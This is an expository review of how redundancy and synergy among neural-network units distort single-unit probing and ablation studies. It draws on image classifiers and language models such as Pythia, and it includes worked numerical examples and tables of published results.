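Gutknecht and colleagues also trained networks with dropout in one of the three layers. For every training image, they set one randomly chosen unit in that layer to zero. This cut the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left overall accuracy essentially unchanged. Zeroing a single unit after training reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average.

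The degree of redundancy changed much less, with only a moderate rise in the earliest of the three layers. So single-unit probes would probably have shown only small differences between networks trained with and without dropout, while single-unit ablations showed a huge difference. This is possible because vulnerability can be low without high redundancy.

The test was also unusually favourable to dropout, because the researchers damaged the networks in the way that training had prepared them for. The later layers had learned to use a layer's output with one unit at zero, whereas the later layers of an ordinary network may never have received such an input. The fall in vulnerability shows that the information itself became more robust, but some of the benefit probably came from the later layers being better prepared for the damage.

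It's hard to know how far these results extend to larger networks. Removing one of five units does severe damage, and a layer with thousands of units has far more units that could serve as backups.

### How units can become more distinct and more redundant

An earlier result, discussed by Gutknecht and colleagues, seems to contradict the findings on digit classifiers. Tax and colleagues sampled pairs of units in restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network, and found that the unique information in each pair rose over training. They interpreted this as growing specialization.

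Both results can hold in the same network. Suppose four units learn a label made up of two independent bits, with two units holding the first bit and two holding the second. In four of the six possible pairs, the units hold different bits, so each carries a full bit of unique information. A researcher who averaged over pairs would conclude that the units had specialized. But two units hold each bit, so the layer as a whole has a degree of redundancy of 2 and a degree of vulnerability of 0.

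Gutknecht and colleagues think their networks are consistent with this arrangement, in which groups specialize and the units within a group support one another. They also relate their results to a study of the same kind of classifier by Ehrlich and colleagues, which found that the number of units you have to read together to recover a typical piece of information falls towards one over training. The rise in redundancy and the fall in vulnerability suggest that each piece of information becomes available from each of several units, although Ehrlich and colleagues' finding alone could also mean that it moves into a single special unit.

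### Interchangeable groups in wide networks

Larger image networks can develop redundancy between whole groups of units. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the units in a network's last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and tested the network without retraining it. In a network with 512 units in that layer, trained to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, about 100 random units were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the training images. Linear regression on such a subset also reconstructed the whole layer's activations almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors looked like independent noise.

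Doimo and colleagues call these interchangeable subsets *clones*. A layer of 512 units can hold five clones of about 100 units each. A clone contained about 50 of 512 units in a network that classified digits as odd or even, and about 200 of 1,024 in a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Two clones can be interchangeable even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. In the CIFAR-10 network, the last layer's activations varied along only about 12 dimensions, so 512 units had to overlap heavily, but each could still represent a different mixture of those dimensions. If so, the network could lose any one unit with little effect, while a probe of that unit might find only a small part of the information in its clone. The low dimension also suggests that within-class variation had shrunk but not vanished, since complete collapse would leave only ten points, one for each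 class.

Clones formed in two phases. Until about epoch 160, the subsets gradually came to represent the same content, and the errors in reconstructing the full layer became less correlated. At that point the full network classified every training image correctly. Over about the next 20 epochs, the subsets caught up, and those with 128 or more units also reached zero training error. Accuracy on new images improved in both phases, but mostly in the first.

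Neither width nor long training was enough by itself to produce clones. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same network without weight decay, the reconstruction errors remained correlated and no clones formed. None formed in networks trained on ImageNet either, even with 8,192 units in the last layer. The widest of these networks still got about 8% of its training images wrong, and half of its last layer wasn't enough to reconstruct the rest of the layer. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the layer was too narrow to represent everything relevant more than once.

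Casper and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay and dropout had only modest effects on how the number of redundant units grew with width. The findings may differ because the studies measured different kinds of redundancy. Casper and colleagues count a unit as redundant if it is close to a weighted sum of others, which can happen long before the layer splits into subsets that each fit all the training data. Weight decay may be necessary for such complete clones to form but much less important for partial overlap.

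Language models resemble the ImageNet networks more than the CIFAR-10 ones in this respect. They train on enormous amounts of text, much of it only a few times, and can't predict it perfectly. If clones form only in networks that fit their training data, they may be rare in language models.

### Duplicate filters

Another way to look for redundancy is to compare the units' incoming weights, or *filters*, instead of their activations. In *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller did this for networks trained on CIFAR-10. They linked any two filters whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9) and counted the resulting groups. If every filter were distinct, there would be as many groups as units.

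| Units in the first layer | Groups without dropout | Groups with a dropout rate of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 91 | 97 |
| 500 | 277 | 285 |
| 1,000 | 356 | 384 |

Making the layer ten times wider produced only about four times as many groups, so most of the extra units were near-duplicates. Some of the new filters did respond to finer differences, such as between shades of brown. These were fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole image. Convolutional networks, whose units each apply a small filter across the image, had few near-duplicates in the first layer and none in later ones.

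In a network with 500 first-layer units, redundancy rose and then fell during training. The filters started out almost unrelated. Groups of similar filters appeared at the first sharp drop in the training loss, and the filters then gradually became more distinct again. Comparing only the beginning and end of training would have missed the peak.

Dropout reduced the number of duplicates slightly, although it made other small networks more redundant. Both can be true because dropout encourages units to back each other up, which they can do without having similar weights. The evidence on duplicates is mixed, however. *RED* (2021) describes a method that compresses networks by merging redundant units. When a 56-layer network was trained with dropout in its last layer, merging removed considerably more parameters on average than without dropout, but the results varied widely between runs.

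RoyChowdhury and colleagues mention two penalties, DeCov and OrthoReg, that are meant to prevent duplication. Both discourage correlations during training and so keep the units of a layer diverse.

### Language models during pretraining

Several studies have followed language models through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. None seems to report the degree of redundancy between single units or an equivalent measure. The closest evidence is about how many units control a behaviour.

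Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The models had to continue phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP units by their contribution at the subject ("key" or "keys") and estimated the smallest group of top-ranked units that met two conditions. Replacing the units' activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in their activations from the phrase's singular or plural counterpart had to move the model at least halfway to the opposite preference.

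| Training step | Units needed, Pythia-1b | Units needed, eight runs of Pythia-410m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 555 | 345–766 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 29–311 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 14–178 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9–58 |
| 143,000 (end) | 31 | 6–58 |

The models had already learned the task by step 2,000, and Pythia-1b's accuracy fell slightly afterwards, from 99.0% to 94.8%. So control became concentrated in far fewer units without any improvement in the behaviour. The number of units doesn't fall at every step, and in Pythia-1b most of the units that mattered at step 18,000 still mattered at the end.

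The groups shrank to a small fraction of their original size during training, which is some evidence against growing redundancy, at least in what a model uses. If 100 identical units contributed equally to the choice of verb, a researcher would have to change 50 of them to move the model halfway, so the groups should have grown if training multiplied such copies. But the large early groups may not have consisted of copies, since different units could have handled different nouns. A probe might also still read whether the subject is plural from units outside the final groups, because the tests measured only control of the verb.

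In two other runs of Pythia-410m, by contrast, control spread across more units again when the training loss suddenly spiked. In one run, the group grew from 35 units at step 50,000 to 255 at the end of training, and only one of the original 35 was still in it.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy between attention heads, rather than neurons, across training checkpoints of Pythia-1b in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They recorded how strongly each head responded as the model generated text, then calculated the redundancy and synergy between every pair of heads. Early in training, there was no clear pattern. By the end, heads in the middle layers interacted mostly through synergy, while heads in the early and late layers were more redundant.

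Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the model's heads by synergy and by redundancy, then compared the ranks. Some heads must always rank highest for redundancy, even if redundancy in the whole model falls. Their results therefore show where redundancy is concentrated, but not whether the model became more redundant overall.

Other studies suggest that findings from one checkpoint may not hold at another. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The units that mattered within an expert were mostly the same from one checkpoint to the next, with median correlations of 0.94 in one model and 0.84 in another. But the small changes added up over pretraining, and the correlations between the first and last checkpoints were only 0.34 and 0.45. A unit could lose its importance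 whether or not others carry the same information, so the result is weak evidence about redundancy.

Ablation is also hard to interpret for much of pretraining, because it can do little to lower performance on a task the model can't yet do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tracked a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, through about 4 trillion tokens of text. On three of the tasks, its accuracy stayed near chance for most of that time. Researchers who relied on ablation could easily mistake its small effect there for redundancy.

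Redundancy also depends on the random seed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their seeds. For one task, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from another prompt, usually switched the model to that prompt's answer. One head was enough in one run and another run needed five, although the two models had similar accuracy (99% and 97%). Measuring redundancy at every checkpoint of a single run would therefore not be enough to show how pretraining usually changes it.

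## What redundancy does to single-unit probing

A single-unit probe's score is correct however redundant the network is, but redundancy can mislead a researcher who uses the score to decide where the network represents a property, which units matter most, or whether a layer represents the property at all.

### Many units that each look like the location

When units are redundant, you can't treat their individual scores as shares of a total. Suppose 1,000 units in a layer are exact copies, and each distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones with 90% accuracy. Each unit then carries 0.53 bits about grammatical number. A researcher who tests any one of them will find a "number neuron", although the other 999 are identical. The single-unit scores add up to 531 bits, but the layer as a whole still carries only 0.53 bits, and a subject's grammatical number contains at most 1 bit of information.

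*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) originally reported the "hallucination neurons" that Cavus and colleagues re-examined. It identified them in six language models, usually keeping fewer than one unit in a thousand. In Mistral-7B, a classifier that read only the selected units correctly classified 78.4% of answers to trivia questions, compared with 61.7% for one that read the same number of random units. The selected units did better in 23 of 24 such comparisons across models and question sets.

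This is good evidence that the selected units are more informative than average. It doesn't show that the other units lack the information, because a small random set could do badly even if thousands of units carry a weak version of the same signal.

### Two noisy copies and a sparse probe

Researchers often search many units at once with a *sparse probe*, a linear probe that can draw on every unit but ends up using only a few. A common way to build one is to add an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, to the error that training minimizes. This method, known in regression as the lasso, drives most weights to exactly zero, and researchers report the units whose weights are not zero.

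Suppose units A and B are noisy copies of the same signal, with a correlation of 0.99, and unit C carries a different and much weaker clue. With everything scaled to variance 1, the probe predicts the property y by minimizing

½ · average of (y − w₁A − w₂B − w₃C)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|)

where λ, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1. In a sample of 200 texts, A has a correlation of 0.90 with y, B has 0.89 and C has 0.30, and C is uncorrelated with both A and B. With 200 texts, chance alone could easily produce the gap between A and B.

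1. A has the highest correlation, so it enters first. Its best weight is 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.80.
2. A already accounts for most of what B could contribute. The covariance between B and the remaining error is 0.89 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.098. A unit gets a nonzero weight only if this number exceeds λ, so B gets nothing.
3. A accounts for none of C's clue. The covariance between C and the remaining error is still 0.30, and C gets a weight of 0.30 − 0.1 = 0.20.

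The probe keeps C and drops B, even though B is about three times as strongly correlated with the property as C is. In another sample of 200 texts, B might be slightly more strongly correlated with the property than A, and the probe would then keep B and drop A.

An L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, spreads weight across copies instead.

| Unit | Correlation with the property | Weight with L1 | Weight with L2 |
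| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.89 | 0 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

L2 can rank a strong signal too low when many units copy it. If the layer had ten copies of the strong signal, each would get a weight of only about 0.09 and rank below C. Ranking units by their individual correlations would put the ten copies at the top, so a "top ten" list would contain one signal ten times.

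*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proved a general version of this result for two equally good copies with very little noise. The lasso tends to select either copy with equal probability, and then selects a weaker independent variable before the other copy. Repeating the fit on many subsamples and keeping the variables selected most often can make things worse, because the selections are divided among the copies. With ten equally good copies, each is selected only about a tenth of the time. In a simulation in the paper, many weak variables were selected more often than any of ten strong copies, although any one copy would have predicted better. Counting how often *any* member of a group is selected solves this, provided that the researcher can work out which units form a group.

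The unit that the lasso keeps may not even be one that the network uses. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) warns that the lasso may be unable to distinguish an irrelevant variable from the relevant variables correlated with it.

### Unstable selections in language models

Sparse probes of language models show the instability that this example predicts. When Cavus and colleagues refitted their L1 probe on resampled trivia questions, two fits overlapped about as much as two sets of ten units that share six. When they refitted the probe with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked units, only 3 of the 22 units that L1 had selected across three question sets reappeared.

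The selection could be unstable even without redundancy, because with 348,160 units and at most 2,000 questions per set, almost any selection would vary by chance. Transfer between question sets is better evidence of redundancy. No unit was selected for both the biomedical and the general web questions, yet the probe trained on web questions still separated true from false biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.81. (AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Entirely different sets of units can therefore detect much the same thing.

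*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found that L1 selection and ranking units by their individual AUROC selected largely different units. For text from four of the language models it studied, L1 kept 58 to 74 units, while the AUROC ranking kept 238 to 784.

The number of units that a sparse probe keeps also depends heavily on the set-up, so a result such as "only nine neurons" describes the probe at least as much as the network. Cavus and colleagues' probes kept between 2 and 10 units. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, also used L1 probes to detect hallucinations, in four language models answering medical questions, and their probes kept between 1,619 and 3,806 units from a single layer. They had about ten times as many examples, which may be why their probes kept so many more units.

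Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe may miss important units that are redundant within its data set. They say that finding them all would require repeatedly removing the selected units and probing again.

### Random subsets as a control

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) describes a good control for claims about location. The researchers picked a random 20% of the 2,048 units in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image network trained on ImageNet. A linear probe trained on those units sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes with accuracy within 5% of a whole-layer probe's. Different random picks gave very similar results.

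If only one unit had carried the information, a random fifth of the layer would have included it in one draw out of five, and the results would have varied widely from draw to draw. With ten copies, 89% of draws would include at least one, and with 20 copies, 99% would. The experiment therefore rules out a single location, but it doesn't show that every unit carries the information. If the copies were good enough, having them in about 1% of the layer would be enough to produce the result.

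The result also depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of ResNet50's units for CIFAR-10, but only 20% for a data set with 102 kinds of flower, and still keep 90% of the whole layer's accuracy. This helps reconcile their result with Doimo and colleagues' finding that half of the last layer of an ImageNet network was not enough to reconstruct the rest. Sorting photographs into ten classes needs only a small part of what such a layer represents, so the layer can be very redundant for those classes and much less redundant overall. Nanda and colleagues also found less redundancy when they retrained the network with a narrower layer, and more when they trained it to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool it.

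Anyone who claims that a property is located in particular units should run this control with random sets of several sizes. Gao and colleagues compared their units only with random sets of the same small size. Finding how large a random set must be to match those units would reveal more.

Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected units with random ones in probes for medical hallucinations. They used the best layer of each model, which had 11,008 or 14,336 units. Selection helped mainly when the probe could use fewer than about 50 units, and random sets did as well once it could use about 300.

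| Model | AUROC, selected units | AUROC, 500 random units | AUROC, whole layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

The whole layer does worse than a random sample of it, probably because a probe with more than 10,000 inputs overfits.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, found much the same for general factual questions. They ranked units across all layers of three language models by how differently the units behaved before true and false answers. In all three models, random sets of a few thousand units did slightly better than top-ranked sets (in Mistral-7B, 0.829 against 0.825). One likely reason is that ranking units by their individual scores selects many that carry overlapping information. The lowest-ranked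 units were close to useless, at 0.51 to 0.52, so the information is widespread but not in every unit. Ranking still helped with small sets on trivia questions, where the selected units beat random units from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256.

A random subset of units can perform well, however, even when the units don't duplicate one another. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines use to compare documents. Removing a random half of the numbers reduced performance by less than 10% across six models. When further training made the numbers less correlated, removing half did no more damage than before. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that many of the numbers slightly harm performance, so random removal discards harmful numbers as well as useful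 ones. The random-subset control is therefore a strong test of whether a property is found only in the selected units, but it gives weak evidence about whether the other units duplicate them.

### When every single-unit probe fails

Synergy causes the opposite error. Suppose a signal s is +0.1 for plural subjects and −0.1 for singular ones, and two units share a much larger random fluctuation N with a standard deviation of 1:

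unit A = N + s

unit B = N − s

A threshold on either unit is right only 54% of the time. But subtracting B from A cancels the fluctuation and leaves 2s, so a linear probe that uses both units is always right. A researcher who probed one unit at a time would conclude that the layer hardly represents number.

Common search methods make this error more likely. If the researcher first shortlists the units whose averages differ most between the labels, the shortlist will include neither A nor B. A sparse probe that starts with every unit is more likely to find them, but it needs weights of 5 and −5 to turn a difference of ±0.2 into a prediction of ±1, and an L1 penalty strongly discourages weights that large.

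The closest real example is probably from Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for units in the early layers of language models that respond to compound phrases such as "social security". In a narrow data set, where the other examples contained only one of the two words, they found many single units that detected the phrase almost perfectly. In ordinary text, the same units also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such units separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. Each unit carries some of the information, so this isn't pure synergy. But the narrow data set made it look as if a single unit represented the phrase, when the reliable signal was in the combination of units.

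Three units may not jointly encode a single feature, even if a probe does much better with all three than with one. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players. A network might have separate units for being alive, being female and playing soccer, and a probe could combine them even if the network never did.

The simplest way to guard against missing a property is to probe the whole layer as well. But as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a whole-layer probe can combine weak clues from many units, so its success doesn't show where in the layer the property is.

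### Good probes with bad rankings

Researchers often test a ranking of units by training a probe on the top few and reporting its accuracy. In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They ranked the units of multilingual BERT in three ways. One used the weights of a linear probe, another used a probe that assumes normally distributed activations (the "Gaussian" probe), and the third measured how much a unit's average activation differs between labels. They tested both probes with each ranking, its reverse, and a random ranking, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

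Only about half of the combinations had the proper rankings always beating the random one and the random one always beating the reversed ones. In many of the others, one probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other probe did with its own best ranking. Sometimes this was because the Gaussian probe had memorized which words have which label. Antverg and Belinkov detected this by giving words random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing them. Redundancy makes it even harder to tell a good ranking from a good probe, since a good probe can do well with badly ranked units if most units carry some of the information.

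There is no ground truth for ranking neurons, so *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) scores each method by how well its chosen units agree with those chosen by other methods. In a redundant network, this could penalize a method unfairly, because two methods can choose different copies of the same signal and both be right.

Antverg and Belinkov also compared how well the rankings find units that the model uses, not just units that encode a property. The Gaussian probe was usually the most accurate, especially with few units, but its ranking was poor at finding units the model uses. They applied the shifting test described earlier to singular and plural Spanish words, in the last layer they studied. Shifting 140 units chosen by the Gaussian ranking made the model produce the right word with the wrong grammatical number in 16% of cases, compared with 40% when they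 shifted 80 units chosen by the simple difference in averages.

The same gap appears in newer models. Vankadaru and colleagues found that changing the activations of the units most associated with hallucination affected the models' answers hardly more than changing random units did. None of 16 comparisons was significant, although some had too few hallucinations to detect an effect. They intervened in only one layer at a time, so broader changes might still work. Gao and colleagues had more success with a different behaviour. Amplifying the units they selected generally made models more willing to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions.

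Localization can sometimes succeed despite redundancy. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of "value neurons" that encode how much reward the model can expect. Their positions carried over between data sets and models, and interventions tied them specifically to reward. Neurons picked arbitrarily from a large group of copies would be unlikely to recur in the same positions, so the recurrence is better evidence of localization than a high probe score.

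### Probes as detectors

These errors matter little if a probe only needs to detect whether information is present. Someone who wants a warning when a model is about to answer falsely doesn't need to know whether the probe reads the only informative units or a few of several thousand. Cavus and colleagues' probes did this with an AUROC of up to 0.97 on biomedical questions.

Redundancy makes a detector more robust if the detector reads many units. Suppose ten units each carry the same signal plus independent noise with the same variance as the signal. One unit has a correlation of 0.71 with the signal, and the average of all ten has a correlation of 0.95. If three of the ten got stuck at a constant value, the average would still have a correlation of 0.94. A sparse probe that reads only one unit would fail completely if that unit got stuck. An L1 penalty, which is popular for finding the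 few neurons behind a behaviour, can therefore be a poor choice for a detector that has to keep working when the network changes slightly.

This protection covers failures that affect units separately. It doesn't help if the copies share their noise, or if they stop being copies when the inputs change. Two units might be interchangeable on trivia questions but behave differently on legal ones. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested hallucination probes in five language models across six domains, including law, finance and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain a probe was trained on and 0.563 in a new one, which is not much better than guessing.

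## What redundancy does to single-unit ablation

Ablation tests whether a network uses a unit, but the result also depends on the later layers. Their weights stay fixed, so they can't switch to other units that carry the same information, which can make a dispensable unit look essential. Redundancy can also have the opposite effect and make an important unit look unimportant.

### Lost information and fixed weights

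Suppose an intact network has a loss of L₀, and ablating one unit raises the loss to L_frozen. Someone then retrains the later layers to do as well as possible without that unit, which brings the loss down to L_refit. The damage from the ablation has two parts:

L_frozen − L₀ = (L_refit − L₀) + (L_frozen − L_refit)

The first part of the effect comes from losing information that the remaining units don't carry. If another unit is an exact copy of the removed one, this part is zero. The second part arises only because the later layers keep their old weights. An ordinary ablation measures the sum of the two, so a large effect doesn't tell you how much information was lost.

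Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, came close to separating the two parts. They took VGG-19, an image network trained on ImageNet, and removed a quarter of the filters in one of the two layers where removal did the most damage. They then retrained the network with the layers before the damaged one held fixed. One pass through the training images brought top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose label is among the network's five best guesses) to within 1 percentage point of its original value. When they repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer was gone, accuracy still recovered to within 4 points.

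Most of the immediate damage therefore came from weights that hadn't adapted. But the surviving filters in the damaged layer may also have learned during the retraining, so the experiment could overestimate how much information they already carried.

### Zero and mean ablation of ten units

The earlier population of ten interchangeable units shows how a tiny loss of information can cause serious damage when the weights are fixed. Suppose each unit's activation averages 4 for the first stimulus and 6 for the second, and a later unit sums all ten activations. The later unit classifies the stimulus as the second if the sum is above 50, and it is correct 99.92% of the time, as before.

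If you set one unit to zero, the average sums fall from 40 and 60 to 36 and 54. The best threshold would now be 45, but the later unit still uses 50, so it misses the second stimulus about 9% of the time. If you instead set the unit to its mean of 5, the average sums become 41 and 59. They move slightly closer together because a tenth of the signal is gone, but 50 is still halfway between them.

| | Accuracy, independent units | Accuracy, units that share information |
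| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 99.92% | 99.92% |
| One unit at its mean | 99.87% | 99.90% |
| One unit at zero | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| One unit at zero, threshold moved to 45 | 99.87% | 99.90% |

For the independent units, the lost information lowers accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, and the shift lowers it by another 4.4. Sharing information hardly reduces the effect of the shift, because the shift's size depends on the unit's average activation, not on the information it carries about the stimulus. If the averages were 9 and 11 and the threshold were 100, zeroing one independent unit would reduce accuracy to 68%, although the unit would carry as much information as before.

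Ablation can cause errors even when the units are perfect copies. Suppose all ten units are noiseless and identical, with an activation of 4 for the first stimulus and 6 for the second. Setting two of them to zero brings the sums to 32 and 48, both below the later unit's threshold of 50, so it always fails to respond to the second stimulus. The stimulus could still be read perfectly from any one of the eight remaining units. If you set ablated units to their mean activation instead of zero, you can ablate nine of the ten without causing any errors.

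Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that holding a unit at any constant k is equivalent to deleting it and adding w × k to the bias b of each next-layer unit that reads it with weight w. Zero and mean ablation therefore delete the same information, and any difference between their results comes entirely from the readout. Running both takes little compute and can show that the readout matters, but matching results don't prove that it doesn't.

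Replacing a unit's activation with its mean doesn't always do less damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that zero did significantly less damage in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Zero did less damage in their networks trained with dropout, but the mean sometimes did less in those trained with weight decay. As described earlier, Li and Janson found that the mean did less damage in GPT-2 small.

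A likely reason is that many units in image networks are off most of the time. A unit might have an activation of 0 for 95% of images and 20 for the rest, so its mean would be 1, a value it never takes. Dropout also trains the later layers with some of their inputs set to 0.

### Selective units that seemed not to matter

Researchers have often taken a special interest in units that respond mainly to one class of input. Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend on such units more than on others. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

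(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. (In convolutional networks, they counted all the activations of one filter across the image as a single unit.)

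Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network, and suggested that such units may even harm performance.

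Selectivity is an imperfect measure of information, because a unit that carries a little information about every class scores low. But the results were similar with mutual information instead. This could be because other units duplicate more of what the informative units carry, although the experiment didn't test for duplication.

Their results on batch normalization also suggest redundancy. This training technique rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and variance. It made units less selective, but it increased the mutual information between each unit and the class and made the networks more robust to the removal of many units. Sharing information had the same two effects in the ten-unit example. Batch normalization may instead have just made the later layers better at tolerating shifts.

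### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They studied AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. One of its units responded to beds. Setting it to zero reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. These losses barely show in overall accuracy because a 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

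Many other units had effects like the bed unit's. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a fall of over 10 points in at least one class when removed, and removing a waterfall unit lowered the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing a more selective unit also tended to do more damage to the class it affected most.

Almost any ablation will look harmful if it is judged by the worst-affected of 365 classes, so as a control, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activations, removed one of the resulting directions and rotated back. This typically did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a real unit, which is good evidence that the units themselves specialize to some extent.

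A small average effect from ablation doesn't show that a unit is redundant. The bed unit looked unimportant because the average included hundreds of scenes without beds, but other units couldn't replace it for bedrooms.

Units that serve the same class may still have partly compensated for one another. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy for a given class, that accuracy fell by 28 points on average after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. Recognizing a scene class therefore seems to depend on a small group of units, and ablating them one at a time reveals only part of what the group does.

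### Pairs of units

If two units back each other up, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Meyes and colleagues looked for such pairs in a small digit classifier with 94.6% accuracy, which had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. Removing a single first-layer unit lowered accuracy by about 1 to 44.5 percentage points, so some of these units had very little backup.

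Removing some pairs of units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. For one pair, more than half of the images of a 6 were still classified correctly after either unit was removed, but not after both were. Single-unit ablation would not have revealed this dependence.

However, extra damage from removing a pair of units doesn't prove that they are redundant. Meyes and colleagues removed units by setting them to zero, and the shifts this causes can also add up. In the ten-unit example, zeroing one independent unit causes a loss of 4.5 points, so two separate removals add up to 9. Zeroing both at once causes a loss of 38, because the average sum for the second stimulus falls to 48, below the threshold. With mean ablation, the joint loss is only 0.16 points, compared with 0.11 for the two separate losses added together. Almost all of the extra damage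 from zeroing comes from the fixed threshold.

Removing any one of four first-layer units in the digit classifier made little difference. The incoming weights of these units had hardly changed from their random starting values, and across 20 further networks, units whose weights had changed more tended to matter more. So the four units were probably unused rather than backed up by others.

### Comparing units within and across layers

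Amjad and colleagues thought redundancy made single-unit ablation too weak a test of whether informative units matter, so they used cumulative ablation. They ranked the units by a measure such as mutual information, removed them in that order, and tracked the error. If informative units matter, removing the least informative ones first should raise the error less than removing units at random.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the hidden units of a digit classifier together, removing the least informative units first hurt performance more than removing units at random, and much more in networks trained with dropout. This seemed to confirm the findings of Morcos and colleagues. But when Amjad and colleagues ranked each layer separately, informative units generally did matter more.

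The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when you combine the groups. Suppose two first-layer units carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits about the class, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two second-layer units carry 0.6 and 0.7 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more informative unit matters more within each layer, but when you combine the layers, more informative units tend to matter less.

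Redundancy can produce this pattern. In the networks that Amjad and colleagues studied, first-layer units individually carried little information about the class, but the second layer depended on the features they computed. Second-layer units were individually informative but highly redundant. In one network that classified pictures of clothing, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 second-layer units had a negligible effect.

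In a network trained on CIFAR-10, two layers tolerated ablation for different reasons. The fourth hidden layer had 500 units, and researchers had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones to destroy the network's ability to classify. Yet 100 of those units were enough for full performance, which suggests considerable redundancy. The third hidden layer had 250 units, of which only about 70 were active. Removing those 70 destroyed performance, but removing all the others hardly mattered because they were inactive.

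Pooling layers can't fully explain the earlier result, though, because Morcos and colleagues also checked their layers separately. They found that the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from early layers, and that later layers showed no relationship. Batch normalization may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between information and importance in networks trained with it. Amjad and colleagues suggest that batch normalization combined with dropout increases redundancy in the deeper layers, but they didn't test this.

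### Changing selectivity during training

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raised the more basic objection that single-unit ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because it removes a unit only after the network has trained with it. They also warned that redundancy could make a critical property look unimportant.

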